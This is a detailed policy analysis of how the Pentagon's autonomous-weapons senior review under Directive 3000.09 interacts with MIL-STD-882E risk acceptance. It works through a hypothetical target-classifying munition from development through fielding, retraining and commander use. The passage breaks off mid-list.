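NSPM-11 does not mention the senior review. The new directive must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" as well as rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI. The Pentagon could cite the goal of rapid deployment to shorten the review, or the goals of testing and reliability to add numerical thresholds to it.

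The White House argues that previous administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has also argued for speed. His office is one of the three that approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. According to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, Michael told a conference that the war in Ukraine had caught the United States "flat-footed", but also insisted on appropriate human judgment at every level.

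CSIS adds that Russia already fields fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learns from each engagement, and that the United States cannot match this learning by deliberating. Its analysts want the military to gain experience in training and exercises first. The directive would allow much of this, since tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

A recent memo on counter-drone systems shows how the Pentagon might speed up other approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth told commanders in September to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials must give a signed explanation when they reject a request, and they must issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. The memo doesn't apply to the senior review under Directive 3000.09. If a new version of the directive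 adopted the same rules, an official could still refuse the example munition, but would probably find it easier to approve it for a limited time while waiting for more test results.

Soldiers can die if a delay forces them to fight without a weapon that would have protected them. But it is hard to tell how much delay the senior review causes. Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. The review might have caused delay indirectly if developers avoided designs that would need it, but there is little public evidence either way.

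The administration points to the chain of command for accountability, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 calls a central pillar of the policy. However, the passage in the memorandum that makes commanders and agency heads accountable covers obligations such as protecting civil liberties and avoiding unlawful surveillance, but not attacks on the wrong target.

In a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the human operator and the chain of command. The official also claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop". This is misleading, because the senior review exists largely for weapons that can select and engage targets without further input from an operator.

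Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, is worried about the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American forces, and asked for answers to six questions by 26 June:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to make allies restrict American access to their bases and airspace?
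3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the danger that adversaries will manipulate weapons into causing such incidents?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how often does it do so?
6. Who is responsible for dealing with civilian harm from these weapons, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's organisation for such weapons, have its own staff for this?

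Senior reviewers are supposed to consider enemy action, but a quick review would give testers less time to find, before an enemy does, the decoys and paint patterns that fool a classifier.

Gallego's questions also concern allies and foreign civilians, who have no representative when an acquisition official accepts a classifier's risk. Gallego did not ask who should accept the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. NOTUS reported the following week that Gallego had not yet received a reply, although the deadline had not passed.

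An article in Just Security recommends that the Pentagon clarify what counts as a "specific target group", which would affect which weapons need senior approval. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones may then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator has still selected the targets. Under a strict definition, the swarm would be an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, but it could avoid that review as a semi-autonomous weapon if the definition were loose.

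CSIS would go further and extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. A program that assigned targets to a hundred ordinary munitions might then need senior approval, even if none of the munitions did. The Pentagon would also have to adapt the criteria. It is unclear, for instance, what geographic limit would suit a program that directs attacks across an entire theatre of war.

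Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was less concerned about the update because he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons. He saw more value in Congress passing a law to protect human judgment over the use of force. The Senate's June version of the annual defence bill would have written some of the directive's testing requirements into law and required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

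A law would be harder to change than a directive that the Pentagon has to review every year. Annual reviews could help the criteria keep up with the technology, but they could also change the criteria between a weapon's two approvals. If the example munition took three years to develop, its designers might have to meet requirements at fielding that did not exist when they started.

The update may also need to cover a new buyer of weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Project Agincourt has until 31 December to confer with Congress about acquisition powers for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate existing powers to the command. Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, so the new command's weapons would still need the review unless they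 were exempt. The directive's list of officials responsible for submitting weapons includes the head of Special Operations Command but not the head of the new command, whom the Pentagon could add.

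## Taking one weapon through both approvals

Suppose the Army spends four years on the example munition. It launches the first armed prototype in month 6, starts formal development in month 12 and sends the munition to its first unit in month 48. Officials might sign a dozen risk acceptances in that time, because one is due before each exposure to a known hazard. The senior reviewers would have to approve the weapon only twice.

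### The joint timeline

| Month | Event | Risk acceptance | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | First live launch, on a cleared range | Due before the launch | Not needed |
| 12 | Start of formal development | Not needed for the decision itself | Due before the decision |
| 12 to 36 | Developmental testing | Due before each test or series of similar tests | Not needed |
| 36 to 42 | Operational testing by soldiers | Due before the soldiers start | Not needed |
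| Any time | Exercise or experiment with a unit | Due before the exercise or experiment | Not needed |
| 48 | Fielding | Due for the version that units receive | Due before fielding |

In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense treats tests, demonstrations and fielding as separate events, each with its own risk. The 2012 edition increased the number of definitions in the standard from 14 to 49. According to a presentation archived by NDIA, some of them support the rule on who accepts risks.

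If the range for the first launch is so well cleared that a wrong attack would almost never kill anyone, the general matrix makes the risk medium, and the program manager can accept it. But the classifier has a software criticality index of 1, and by month 6 the programme is unlikely to have finished analysing the classifier's requirements, architecture, design and code. The standard requires the programme to record unfinished work at that index as a high risk. On a strict reading, the component acquisition executive (CAE) would therefore have to accept that risk before the first launch. Clearing the range further would not change this unless it ruled out a death altogether, because the index depends on severity and control, not probability.

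The programme could move the software to a less critical index by changing the test. If a safety officer had to confirm each attack, with several independent devices as a backup, the software might count as redundant and fault-tolerant. The index would then be 2, the unfinished work would count as a serious risk, and an official at the program executive officer (PEO) level could accept it. But the programme would learn less from that test about how the munition behaves on its own.

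In month 12, the reviewers have to decide whether to approve formal development before anyone can accept the risk of the finished weapon. The hazard log contains a "target risk" (the level the program manager plans to reach) and perhaps some risk acceptances for range tests. The classifier that units will use may not exist yet.

Developmental testing then produces the first substantial evidence about error rates. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing and evaluating these tests to assess the risk of failures, but has no role in approving fielding. The three officials who make that decision in month 48 may therefore depend on the under secretary's account of the results.

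Operational testing can again raise the level at which someone must accept the risk, because realistic tests put people near the targets. Suppose soldiers launch munitions without warheads on a range where crewed American vehicles are driving. The classifier picks the wrong object once in 2,000 launches, and one in ten of those impacts would kill somebody, so the probability of a death is 1 in 20,000 per launch. Under MIL-STD-882E, that probability is remote and the risk is serious, so someone at the PEO level has to accept it, with the user representative's concurrence. The three senior reviewers do not have to approve anything, even though soldiers are already using the weapon.

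Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so the programme could take the munition to an exercise without the second senior approval, provided the right officials had accepted the risks. Launches against a real enemy would still need that approval, even if the programme called them an experiment, because they would be operational use.

The distinction may become harder to apply as the Pentagon reorganises. National Law Review predicts that a new Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare will handle operational testing, training and deployment. If the task force tested the munition and deployed it in combat a few months later, somebody would need to record when the testing stopped. The Army also wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires, which probably include this munition, by fiscal year 2028. A four-year programme that started today would miss that date, so its managers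 would be tempted to overlap operational testing with fielding.

The standard and the directive also define fielding slightly differently. Under MIL-STD-882E, fielding means placing a system into operational use with units. The directive's definition includes making a weapon available for operational use, so a crate of munitions stored in a forward depot could already count as fielded. Senior approval would be due before the munitions became available to the commander. An official would have to accept the fuze risk before soldiers handled the munitions, but exposure to the classifier's mistakes would begin only with the first launch, so a programme could argue that acceptance of the classifier risk was due later than senior approval. It would be much safer to have both the approval and the classifier risk acceptance before the crate leaves the United States.

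### What each signature decides

| Who signs | What the official decides | Evidence required | If the official refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Whether to accept a medium or low risk | Log entry with the hazard, its rating and the safeguards | The programme reduces the risk or cancels the exposure |
| User representative | Whether to concur with accepting a serious or high risk | The same log entry; the rules list nothing further | The acquisition official should not accept the risk |
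| Official at the PEO level | Whether to accept a serious risk | Log entry and the user representative's concurrence | The programme reduces the risk or cancels the exposure |
| CAE, or defense acquisition executive | Whether to accept a high risk | Log entry and the user representative's concurrence | The programme reduces the risk or cancels the exposure |
| Secretary of the military department | Whether to support the weapon and submit it for review | A feasible, lawful weapon that meets the directive's standards | The weapon cannot get senior approval |
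| Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman | Whether the weapon may enter formal development | A suitable design, test plans and a preliminary legal review | The programme may not start formal development |
| Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman | Whether the military may field the weapon | Test results, training, monitoring and a legal review | Units may not receive the weapon for operational use |
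| Deputy Secretary of Defense | Whether to waive the senior approvals | An urgent military need; the directive lists nothing further | The weapon goes through the normal review |

MIL-STD-882E requires the government to keep the weapon's configuration and the documents behind each risk acceptance for the life of the system. DoD Directive 3000.09 has no similar rule for the papers that the senior reviewers saw. An investigator ten years later could probably find out what the PEO knew about the classifier, but might have more trouble finding out what the under secretaries knew.

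### How the directive refers to the safety standard

The Department of Defense describes the senior approvals as "supplementary to the requirements in other applicable policies and issuances", so they add a requirement without removing any. The directive's flow chart supports this reading, because an approved programme may proceed only "in accordance with applicable DoD acquisition policies and procedures", which include the acceptance rule in Instruction 5000.88.

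This clause preserves the duty to get risks accepted but does not make acceptance a condition of senior approval. The three officials could approve the munition in month 47 before the CAE had seen the classifier's risk. The CAE would still have to accept a high risk before the programme exposed anyone to it.

The directive cites MIL-STD-882E twice, both times addressing the organisations that build the weapon. Its design policy requires hardware and software to have appropriate system safety in accordance with the standard, and its list of duties for the military departments requires them to develop and implement system safety in the same way.

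The reviewers' criteria use wording similar to the directive's design policy but don't cite MIL-STD-882E. The design policy groups system safety with anti-tamper features and cybersecurity, and cites both the standard and Instruction 8500.01, on cybersecurity. The criterion for formal development has the same grouping but cites only 8500.01. The criterion for fielding cites three documents, none of them MIL-STD-882E. A matching passage in the military departments' duties cites the same three documents and the design policy, so it includes the standard indirectly.

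The drafters may have deliberately left compliance with the standard to the military departments, or they may simply have shortened the list. A reviewer could reasonably insist on evidence of compliance, since the criteria cover system safety and the standard is the Department's method for it.

The directive and Instruction 5000.88 don't cite each other either. The directive's references include Instructions 5000.83, 5000.85 and 5000.89 but not 5000.88. The instruction's references omit the directive, although the directive's 2012 version was in force when the Department of Defense issued the instruction in 2020. The under secretary for policy's office wrote the directive and the office for research and engineering wrote the instruction, which may explain why neither has a step that joins the two processes.

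One sentence in Instruction 5000.88 might connect the two approvals. It requires "fielding decisions" to address the status of all serious and high risks. If the senior approval before fielding is a fielding decision, the reviewers have to consider the classifier's risk whenever the log lists it as serious or high. But the sentence comes just after one about the program manager's reports, so it more likely refers to decisions within the acquisition chain. Even if it does cover the senior approval, the reviewers could address a risk's status by noting that nobody had accepted it yet.

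### When the officials disagree

Suppose the CAE accepts a high risk from the classifier, but the Vice Chairman refuses to approve fielding. The CAE's acceptance cannot override the refusal, so units cannot have the munition. The Army can continue testing if it has risk acceptances that cover the tests. If the Vice Chairman thought the munition made too many mistakes, engineers could raise the classifier's confidence threshold and cut wrong attacks from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. That might change the Vice Chairman's mind, but the risk would be serious under the matrix at either rate. The CAE would have to consider the new configuration because the earlier acceptance covers only the old one.

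Now suppose the three reviewers approve the munition but the CAE won't accept the high risk. Fielding must stop in this case too, because senior approval doesn't replace the acceptance that Instruction 5000.88 requires. The usual remedy would be to improve the munition until the CAE accepted the risk or it was no longer high.

The programme might also bypass the CAE without improving anything. The instruction lets the defense acquisition executive accept high risks too. That official is the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and has just approved the munition for fielding in that role. As worded, the instruction would let the under secretary accept the risk that the CAE refused. This was probably not intended, and the user representative would still have to concur.

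Changing the units would be easier. If the flights last 20 minutes, the classifier's risk is high per flight hour but only serious per munition. If the CAE refused to accept the risk, the programme could switch from flight hours to munitions and ask a more junior official, at the PEO level, to accept it for the same weapon. The programme would have to document its new numerical definitions, and the software procedure might still give a high rating, which would leave the decision with the CAE.

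The program manager alone can accept the risk from a low-rated hazard, such as a hinge on the munition's folding wing that can scratch a soldier's finger. The weapon still needs the senior review, no matter how many of its hazards are rated low.

A wrong engagement, by contrast, should never have a low rating under the standard matrix, because it can kill someone and even an improbable catastrophic mishap is a medium risk. If the classifier's wrong engagements are marked "low", either the programme has used a different matrix or somebody has made a mistake. A log with no entry for wrong engagements is more worrying. All the recorded hazards might then be medium or low, and the munition could reach three of the Pentagon's most senior officials without anyone above the program manager having accepted any risk.

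A defensive weapon can have the opposite combination. Suppose a base has an automatic gun that shoots down incoming drones while an operator watches. Once in 500 engagements, it fires at a friendly crewed aircraft before the operator can react, and the crew could die. The probability is occasional and the severity is catastrophic, so the risk is high. If the gun meets the conditions for a supervised defensive weapon, it needs no senior review, but the CAE must accept the risk and the user representative must concur. The directive's rules on design, testing and legal review still apply. If the programme has logged the hazard, it is clearer who owns the engagement risk for this exempt gun than for a reviewed weapon whose programme has not logged the hazard.

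Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone systems may affect how much new evidence the CAE gets in such a case. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo prohibits the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It also requires them to use existing documentation when another service has already cleared a system. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reissued the memo in November.

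If the Navy had already reviewed the gun for ships at sea, the Army might have to rely on that review when buying it for a base. A base beside a busy airport exposes many more aircraft to the gun, so the Army could argue that the use was different or that the change created new risk. Even if the Army uses the Navy's review as evidence, that shouldn't carry over the Navy's acceptance of the risk. Accepting risk means deciding to expose particular people to it, and the Navy's acquisition executive did not make that decision for the Army's pilots.

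### What an urgent waiver leaves in place

A waiver for urgent military need removes only the senior approvals, so officials still have to accept the risks. They would have to do so even if the Deputy Secretary waived all of the directive's paragraph 1.2.c, including the sentence that calls the approvals supplementary to other requirements. That sentence does not create the other requirements, and Instruction 5000.88 would apply even if the directive had never mentioned it.

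A waiver also does not make the Deputy Secretary the official who accepts the risk. The instruction does not list the Deputy Secretary among the acceptance authorities, and the directive does not require a waiver request to include a hazard log or an error rate. The Deputy Secretary could probably change the acceptance rule by a separate order, but a waiver under the directive does not change it. If the example munition received a waiver, the CAE's or PEO's signature would matter more than usual, because no senior reviewer would have checked the weapon.

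### Does anyone own the engagement risk?

The documents can be read as making the two approvals complementary, because the approvals address different questions and either side can stop the weapon. The supplementary clause fits this reading well. Separating the approvals also helps in practice, because a PEO is under pressure to deliver weapons on time, whereas the under secretary for policy has less to lose from a delay to one programme. If the reviewers also accepted the risk, nobody outside the decision would be left to check it.

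The documents can also be read as allowing the engagement risk to have no single owner. The three reviewers verify that the programme has minimised failures, but do not have to record how much risk remains. The CAE accepts a specific risk, but only if the programme has identified and documented the hazard. If a munition hit a civilian bus, the officials could truthfully say that the reviewers had verified the design and the tests and that nobody had presented the CAE with a risk of hitting buses.

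The hazard log largely determines which of these readings fits a given weapon. If the programme logs wrong engagements and rates the risk high, the CAE accepts it and the reviewers provide a separate check. If the programme rates the risk serious, an official at the PEO level accepts it. If it logs only friendly fire, an official accepts the danger to American troops, but nobody has accepted the danger to civilians. If it logs neither, the senior approvals are the only high-level control over the classifier's mistakes, and they don't make clear who is responsible for the remaining risk.

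Even a complete log may not be enough, because the approval and the risk acceptance can cover different uses. A senior approval covers only particular algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures, and a risk acceptance is also limited in scope. Suppose the reviewers approve the munition for deserts and towns, but the official at the PEO level accepts its risk only in deserts. A unit in a town would then have a weapon approved for use there, but nobody would have accepted the risk. Instruction 5000.88 prohibits exposing the unit to that risk, but a commander who had seen only the approval would have no reason to suspect a problem.

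Having two approvals also gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the acquisition official and the reviewers would each detect a dangerously inaccurate classifier 80% of the time. If they worked from unrelated evidence, only 4% of such classifiers would get past both. But they will probably both rely on tests that the programme designed and ran. In the worst case, gaps in those tests would cause both to miss the same classifiers, and 20% would get through. For example, if the programme never tested the munition near buses, neither the CAE nor the under secretaries would see a failure involving one.

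It is obvious before anyone writes a target classifier's code that it might choose the wrong target. The directive also requires the military departments to design against failures that lead to unintended engagements, and a programme can hardly do that while treating such engagements as an unknown hazard. No rule can make officials accept a risk that nobody has thought of, but that limit applies to hazards such as an unexpected interaction between the fuze and a new radio.

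The complementary reading better describes what the documents require, at least if wrong engagements count as mishaps. In that case, wrong engagements should be in the log, and the right official should accept their risk. But the risk can still end up without a single owner, because the reviewers have no express duty to check that the log entry exists.

### Putting the answer in writing

A programme can remove most of this doubt without waiting for a change in policy. MIL-STD-882E already requires it to document how officials will accept risks and how the user representative will concur. It can use that document to make unintended engagement a top-level hazard and to settle who will accept it. For the example munition, the log entry might contain the following:

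| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Top-level hazard | The munition can attack people or objects that the commander did not intend to attack |
| Causes | Classification errors at night, in snow or in towns; decoys; allied armour in the search area |
| Mishap | Death of people in or near the object |
| Unit of exposure | One munition, with the result for the fleet of 1,000 alongside |
| Probability | 1 in 2,000 per munition and about 39% for the fleet, with the number of trials, the errors observed and the 95% upper bound |
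| Rating | Serious under the general matrix and possibly high under the software procedure; the programme will treat it as high |
| Accepting official | The Army's acquisition executive |
| User representative | A named official of equivalent rank from the command that represents users |
| Limits | Model version, terrain, weather, target types and enemy countermeasures covered |

The causes belong under one hazard, because separate entries could split one high risk into several rated only serious. The entry should exclude collateral damage that a commander foresees and accepts.

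The programme should choose the unit of exposure before the test results arrive, so that nobody can switch from flight hours to munitions because the original rating sent the decision to an official they would rather avoid. Treating the risk as high settles the conflict between the two ratings, but it requires a more senior signature and perhaps more time.

The entry should name the accepting official by post and cite Instruction 5000.88 by number, because the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) does not give it. If the Army's new executives make it unclear who is at the PEO level, the programme needs a written answer before a serious risk comes up.

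Specialists in civilian harm could check the entry for missing causes and propose design features. Hales lists a change to the standard's foreword that names civilian harm mitigation and response planning among the disciplines that should use the system safety method. The order behind that change mentioned adjustable warhead yield and a way to make a weapon safe, in addition to the abort feature.

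The programme should then attach the entry to its request for senior review. Before formal development, the request could include the target risk, the planned tests and any acceptances for earlier launches. Before fielding, it should include the signed acceptance for the version that units will receive and the user representative's concurrence. Briefly comparing the accepted limits with the requested approval would reveal a mismatch such as the one over towns.

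The directive neither requires nor prohibits these attachments. The secretary of the military department, who submits the weapon, could refuse to forward a package without them. The programme could also first consult the Pentagon's working group, which can advise a military department on problems that may come up in the review. Ideally, the three officials would cite the risk acceptance in their approval, so that a later reader could tell which error rate the officials had seen.

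Some programmes already have a document that could include this information. Instruction 5000.88 requires the manager of a major capability programme to maintain a summary of its environmental, safety and health risks, including any external safety reviews and approvals the programme needs. The programme could list the senior review there. It must attach the summary to its systems engineering plan, which the under secretary for research and engineering approves for the largest programmes. The under secretary is also one of the officials who decide on formal development, and would then see the engagement risk in a document they already have to approve. The example munition is probably too small for this, so the Army would have to make a point of sending the summary to the reviewers.

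The Pentagon could require the practice in the update to Directive 3000.09 that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered. The update would need to add only one criterion to the fielding list, that reviewers verify that the appropriate official has accepted the risk of unintended engagement for the same configuration and uses they are approving.

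## After fielding: model updates, new environments and the commander's share of the risk

A risk acceptance and a senior approval can match when the first unit receives its munitions but stop matching within months, as engineers retrain the classifier, units move to other places, and enemies change their decoys. The main reason for revisiting a decision under MIL-STD-882E is new information about a risk, whereas under Directive 3000.09 it is a change in the weapon or its intended use.

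### What reopens each approval

A passage of MIL-STD-882E posted on AcqNotes says that mishap reports, user feedback and experience with similar systems may reveal a new hazard after fielding, or show that a known risk is higher or lower than people had recognised. In either case the appropriate official must accept the revised risk, even if the weapon itself has not changed. If a year of combat shows that the example munition attacks the wrong thing once in 500 engagements instead of once in 2,000, its risk rises from serious to high, and the component acquisition executive (CAE) has to decide whether to accept it.

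The directive requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved, enough to put the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. Error rate is not on that list. Read literally, the directive does not require a new review of the munition if it proves four times as error-prone as the reviewers believed, although the fleet's chance of at least one wrong attack would rise from 39% to about 86%.

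A munition much less reliable than the one the reviewers approved could reasonably be considered outside the scope of their approval, but only if the approval papers state an error rate, and the directive does not require them to.

| What happens | New risk acceptance? | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Combat reports show that the unchanged munition errs once in 500 engagements | Yes, by the CAE | Probably not |
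| The enemy starts using a decoy that fools the unchanged classifier | Yes, if the estimated risk changes | Arguable: the countermeasures differ, but nobody has modified the munition |
| Engineers retrain the classifier and slightly reduce its errors in the same region | Yes, because the configuration and the estimate have changed | Probably not |
| The Army sends a retrained classifier to a very different region | Yes | Yes, if the region is outside the approved scope |

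The second row shows a weakness in the directive's wording. The "substantially differ" test applies to "modified versions" and variants of an approved weapon, so if the Army ships an unmodified munition to a new region, someone could argue that there is no modified version to review. The directive's flow chart doesn't support that argument well, because its test is whether the system falls within a previous approval, and an approval for one environment does not obviously cover another. Commanders must also use these weapons consistently with their testing and approval, which should prevent attacks with the munition there even without a new review.

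### A retrained classifier in a new region

Suppose both original signatures covered use of the munition only in open desert. A year after fielding, a commander in another region asks for it. That region has woods, villages and a lot of farm machinery, so the contractor retrains the classifier on imagery from there.

The directive does not assign anyone to decide whether the change is substantial. As with exemptions, the Army would presumably decide first, probably on the program manager's advice. The program manager has a reason to prefer that the change not be considered substantial, because a substantial change requires two more senior approvals. The Pentagon's working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only at the request of a military department, Special Operations Command, or a defence agency or field activity, so the commander who wants the munition would have to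 go through the Army to get that advice.

A decision that a change is too small to matter may also go unrecorded, because it does not have to be documented the way an exemption does.

Retraining changes the network's weights but not its structure. Because the weights determine what the munition attacks, the unchanged structure is a poor reason to call the algorithm unchanged. The Army does not have to settle that point here, because moving from open desert to woods and villages, against a new enemy that may use different countermeasures, is a substantial change on any fair reading.

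The new review again has two stages, but a few weeks of retraining would normally include neither Milestone B nor a preliminary design review. The Army would have to agree with the under secretary for policy on when the first approval is due. (It cannot simply combine the two, because a different under secretary takes part in each.)

The program manager's engineers rate the risk again. If the new classifier makes two errors in 3,000 independent trials, the observed error rate is 1 in 1,500. This is classed as remote, so the risk is serious and an official at the program executive officer (PEO) level can accept it. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 480, which is classed as occasional, and on that figure the decision would go to the CAE. The standard does not specify which figure to use, but a programme that used the upper bound for the original classifier should use it again.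 Any required software analysis that the engineers skip for the new version still counts as a high risk.

The two answers can differ in either direction. If the Army decides that the change is not substantial but the engineers now rate the risk as high, the CAE must accept it and the senior reviewers may never hear about it. If the change is substantial but the risk is still serious, the PEO-level official can accept the new version, but units cannot have it until the reviewers approve. As at the first fielding, the munition can go to units only after every required approval. Meanwhile, desert units can keep the old version, which both signatures still cover. The Army would then have both versions in its depots and would need to stop the desert version from reaching the wooded region.

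A programme would struggle to defend telling the CAE that a new region had raised the risk to high while telling the Pentagon that the region was not substantially different. To avoid this, it could ask the working group whether the weapon needs another review whenever a change in the weapon or its environment means that a more senior official must accept the risk.

Small updates can also add up. If each monthly update changes the classifier's answer on 1% of a fixed set of test images, no single update looks substantial, but after a year the classifier could answer differently on up to 12% of those images from the version the reviewers approved. The directive compares a modified weapon with the one that was "previously approved", so the Army should measure each update against that version rather than last month's.

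### Who has to keep watching

The service that owns the weapon is mainly responsible for monitoring it to identify when a change in its design or environment calls for more testing. The service coordinates this monitoring with the under secretary for research and engineering and the director of operational test and evaluation. The director sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer also monitors AI in these weapons and advises the secretary of defense.

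When engineers change a weapon after its initial operational testing, testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. The Department of Defense also requires tests of each new "operating state", such as a mode in which the munition searches along a road. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need operational testing again. Retraining a classifier might not add any new states. The munition would still search, track and attack in the same order, but it might attack different things. Testers would still have to check the critical safety features, but the additional requirements for new states and transitions might not apply.

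The senior reviewers have a much smaller role. Before fielding, they verify that a monitoring regime exists to detect changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use, but the directive does not require them to read the results afterwards.

Under DoD Directive 3000.09, monitoring leads to more testing, but the directive does not require anyone to send the findings to the official who accepted the classifier's risk. MIL-STD-882E can close this gap because new evidence about a known hazard calls for a revised risk acceptance, though someone still has to enter the test office's finding in the hazard log.

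Evidence is hard to collect from a single-use munition. The explosion destroys the sensor, so unless the munition transmits its final images or somebody visits the site, nobody may know what it hit. The number of attacks is also small. If the true error rate in the new region is 1 in 500, a unit that makes 100 attacks still has an 82% chance of seeing no errors. The absence of errors in the first 100 attacks is therefore very weak evidence that the retrained classifier is as good as the old one.

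One wrong attack in the first 100 would be more informative. If a programme had considered rates of 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely, it should raise the probability of the worse rate to about 78%. That is a good reason to stop and investigate, but someone may already have died. The programme can learn with less risk to life by flying the sensor over the new region on reconnaissance aircraft and comparing the classifier's classifications with those of human analysts.

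### Fast updates and repeated acceptance

The directive also requires testing to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new input data. Before fielding, reviewers must verify that engineers can do this fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour. The directive does not define "timely" in hours or weeks.

Suppose an enemy decoy causes the munition to attack the wrong target once in 20 engagements. Engineers retrain the classifier in three days, but the tests, the user representative's concurrence and the CAE's signature take six weeks. If the unit keeps making five attacks a week with the old version, it will make 30 attacks during the wait, and on average 1.5 of them will be against the wrong target. The commander could avoid these errors by withholding the munition, but the unit would then have to fight without it for six weeks.

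Skipping the tests is also dangerous, because retraining can fix one error and introduce another. With the new classifier, the weapon might ignore the decoy but start attacking buses. The old acceptance would not cover that risk, and engineers who had spent three days working on decoys would have little reason to look for it.

The Pentagon's newer software rules favour speed. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, covers software in weapons and other systems once it is in acquisition or operational use. It requires the department's components to treat software as never finished, test it continuously instead of only at the end, and delegate decisions to "the lowest practical level". A software team can decide how to retrain a classifier, but it cannot accept the resulting risk and release the classifier by itself. Instruction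 5000.88 assigns serious and high risks to particular officials, and a general preference for delegation is a weak reason to ignore that specific rule.

The software instruction could also make repeated acceptance easier. For each AI capability, the Department of War requires measurable performance benchmarks, satisfactory results before deployment and continuous monitoring in operation. If the programme included the classifier's wrong-target rate among those benchmarks, every update would provide new evidence for the hazard log. The PEO-level official could then compare two numbers instead of waiting for a new report.

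The programme could go further and ask the official to accept a range of future versions in advance. The acceptance might cover any classifier that runs in open desert and completes 3,000 new, independent trials without an error. A version that failed, or a request to use the munition elsewhere, would go back to the official. This would probably fit the purpose of the standard, but it fits the wording less easily, because the wording concerns known risks in a documented configuration and the official would be accepting models that do not exist yet.

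Repeated testing would also weaken the guarantee. A classifier that errs once in 1,000 engagements has about a 5% chance of passing such a test by luck. If engineers submitted twelve versions with this error rate, the chance that at least one passed would be about 46%. The official should therefore see how many versions failed before the one that passed.

Contracts could also give a company some control over updates, but Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that NSPM-11, the June presidential memorandum, calls for clauses preventing any company from disabling or materially modifying an AI system that national security agencies use. Under such a clause, the classifier's manufacturer couldn't send an update straight to munitions in the field. A government official would have to decide on each update, but the clause would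 not determine which official.

### What the commander takes on

Combatant commanders, who direct American forces in a region or for a particular function, have three duties under the directive that bear on engagement risk:

- They must use an autonomous weapon consistently with its design, testing, certification, training, doctrine and approval.
- They must use it with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.
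- They must not use a weapon outside the exempt categories, or modify it to operate outside them, without senior approval.

The first duty matters most in the retraining case. A commander who received munitions approved only for the desert would have to keep them out of the wooded region, even if the Army had concluded that the change was too small to require a new review.

Commanders also accept risk for their own missions. In the Army's risk management process, leaders identify and assess a mission's hazards, choose controls and decide whether to accept the remaining risk, then put the controls in place and supervise. The higher the risk, the more senior the commander who accepts it. "High" is the top risk level in MIL-STD-882E but only the second-highest on the Army's mission scale, where the top level is "extremely high". A commander who reads "high" in a program office document could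 easily underestimate how high the engineers rated the risk.

In practical terms, the commander's decision arguably replaces the earlier decision to accept the risk, because the commander knows the area, can refuse to launch, and makes the last decision before anyone is in danger. The 2015 Air Force policy that Forbes described came close to transferring that decision to commanders, because it let them keep flying aircraft despite a disputed high risk.

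The texts better support reading the commander's decision as a second acceptance of risk. Instruction 5000.88 does not list combatant commanders among the officials who can accept a system's hazards, and the directive requires them to stay within the existing approval, not replace it. The two decisions also concern different parts of the risk. The acquisition official decides whether a classifier with a given weakness is fit to use within certain limits, leaving the commander to decide whether to use it at a particular place and time.

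The split is easiest to see if one counts errors per vehicle instead of per attack. Suppose the classifier mistakes 1 in 20,000 civilian vehicles for armour:

| Where the commander sends the munition | Civilian vehicles it examines per flight | Chance of a wrong attack | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | Serious |
| Near a busy road | 100 | About 1 in 200 | High |

Both rows use the same classifier, and the programme controls how often it misidentifies a vehicle, but the commander controls how many vehicles it classifies. If the risk acceptance states a limit on civilian traffic, the flight near the road is clearly outside it. Without such a limit, a commander might take on a high risk believing that a PEO-level official had already accepted it as serious.

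A commander could not accept this risk in any meaningful sense with only the figure of 1 in 2,000. At a minimum, the commander would need to know:

- which version of the model is in the munition, and what changed since the last one;
- where the programme tested that version and which vehicles it saw there;
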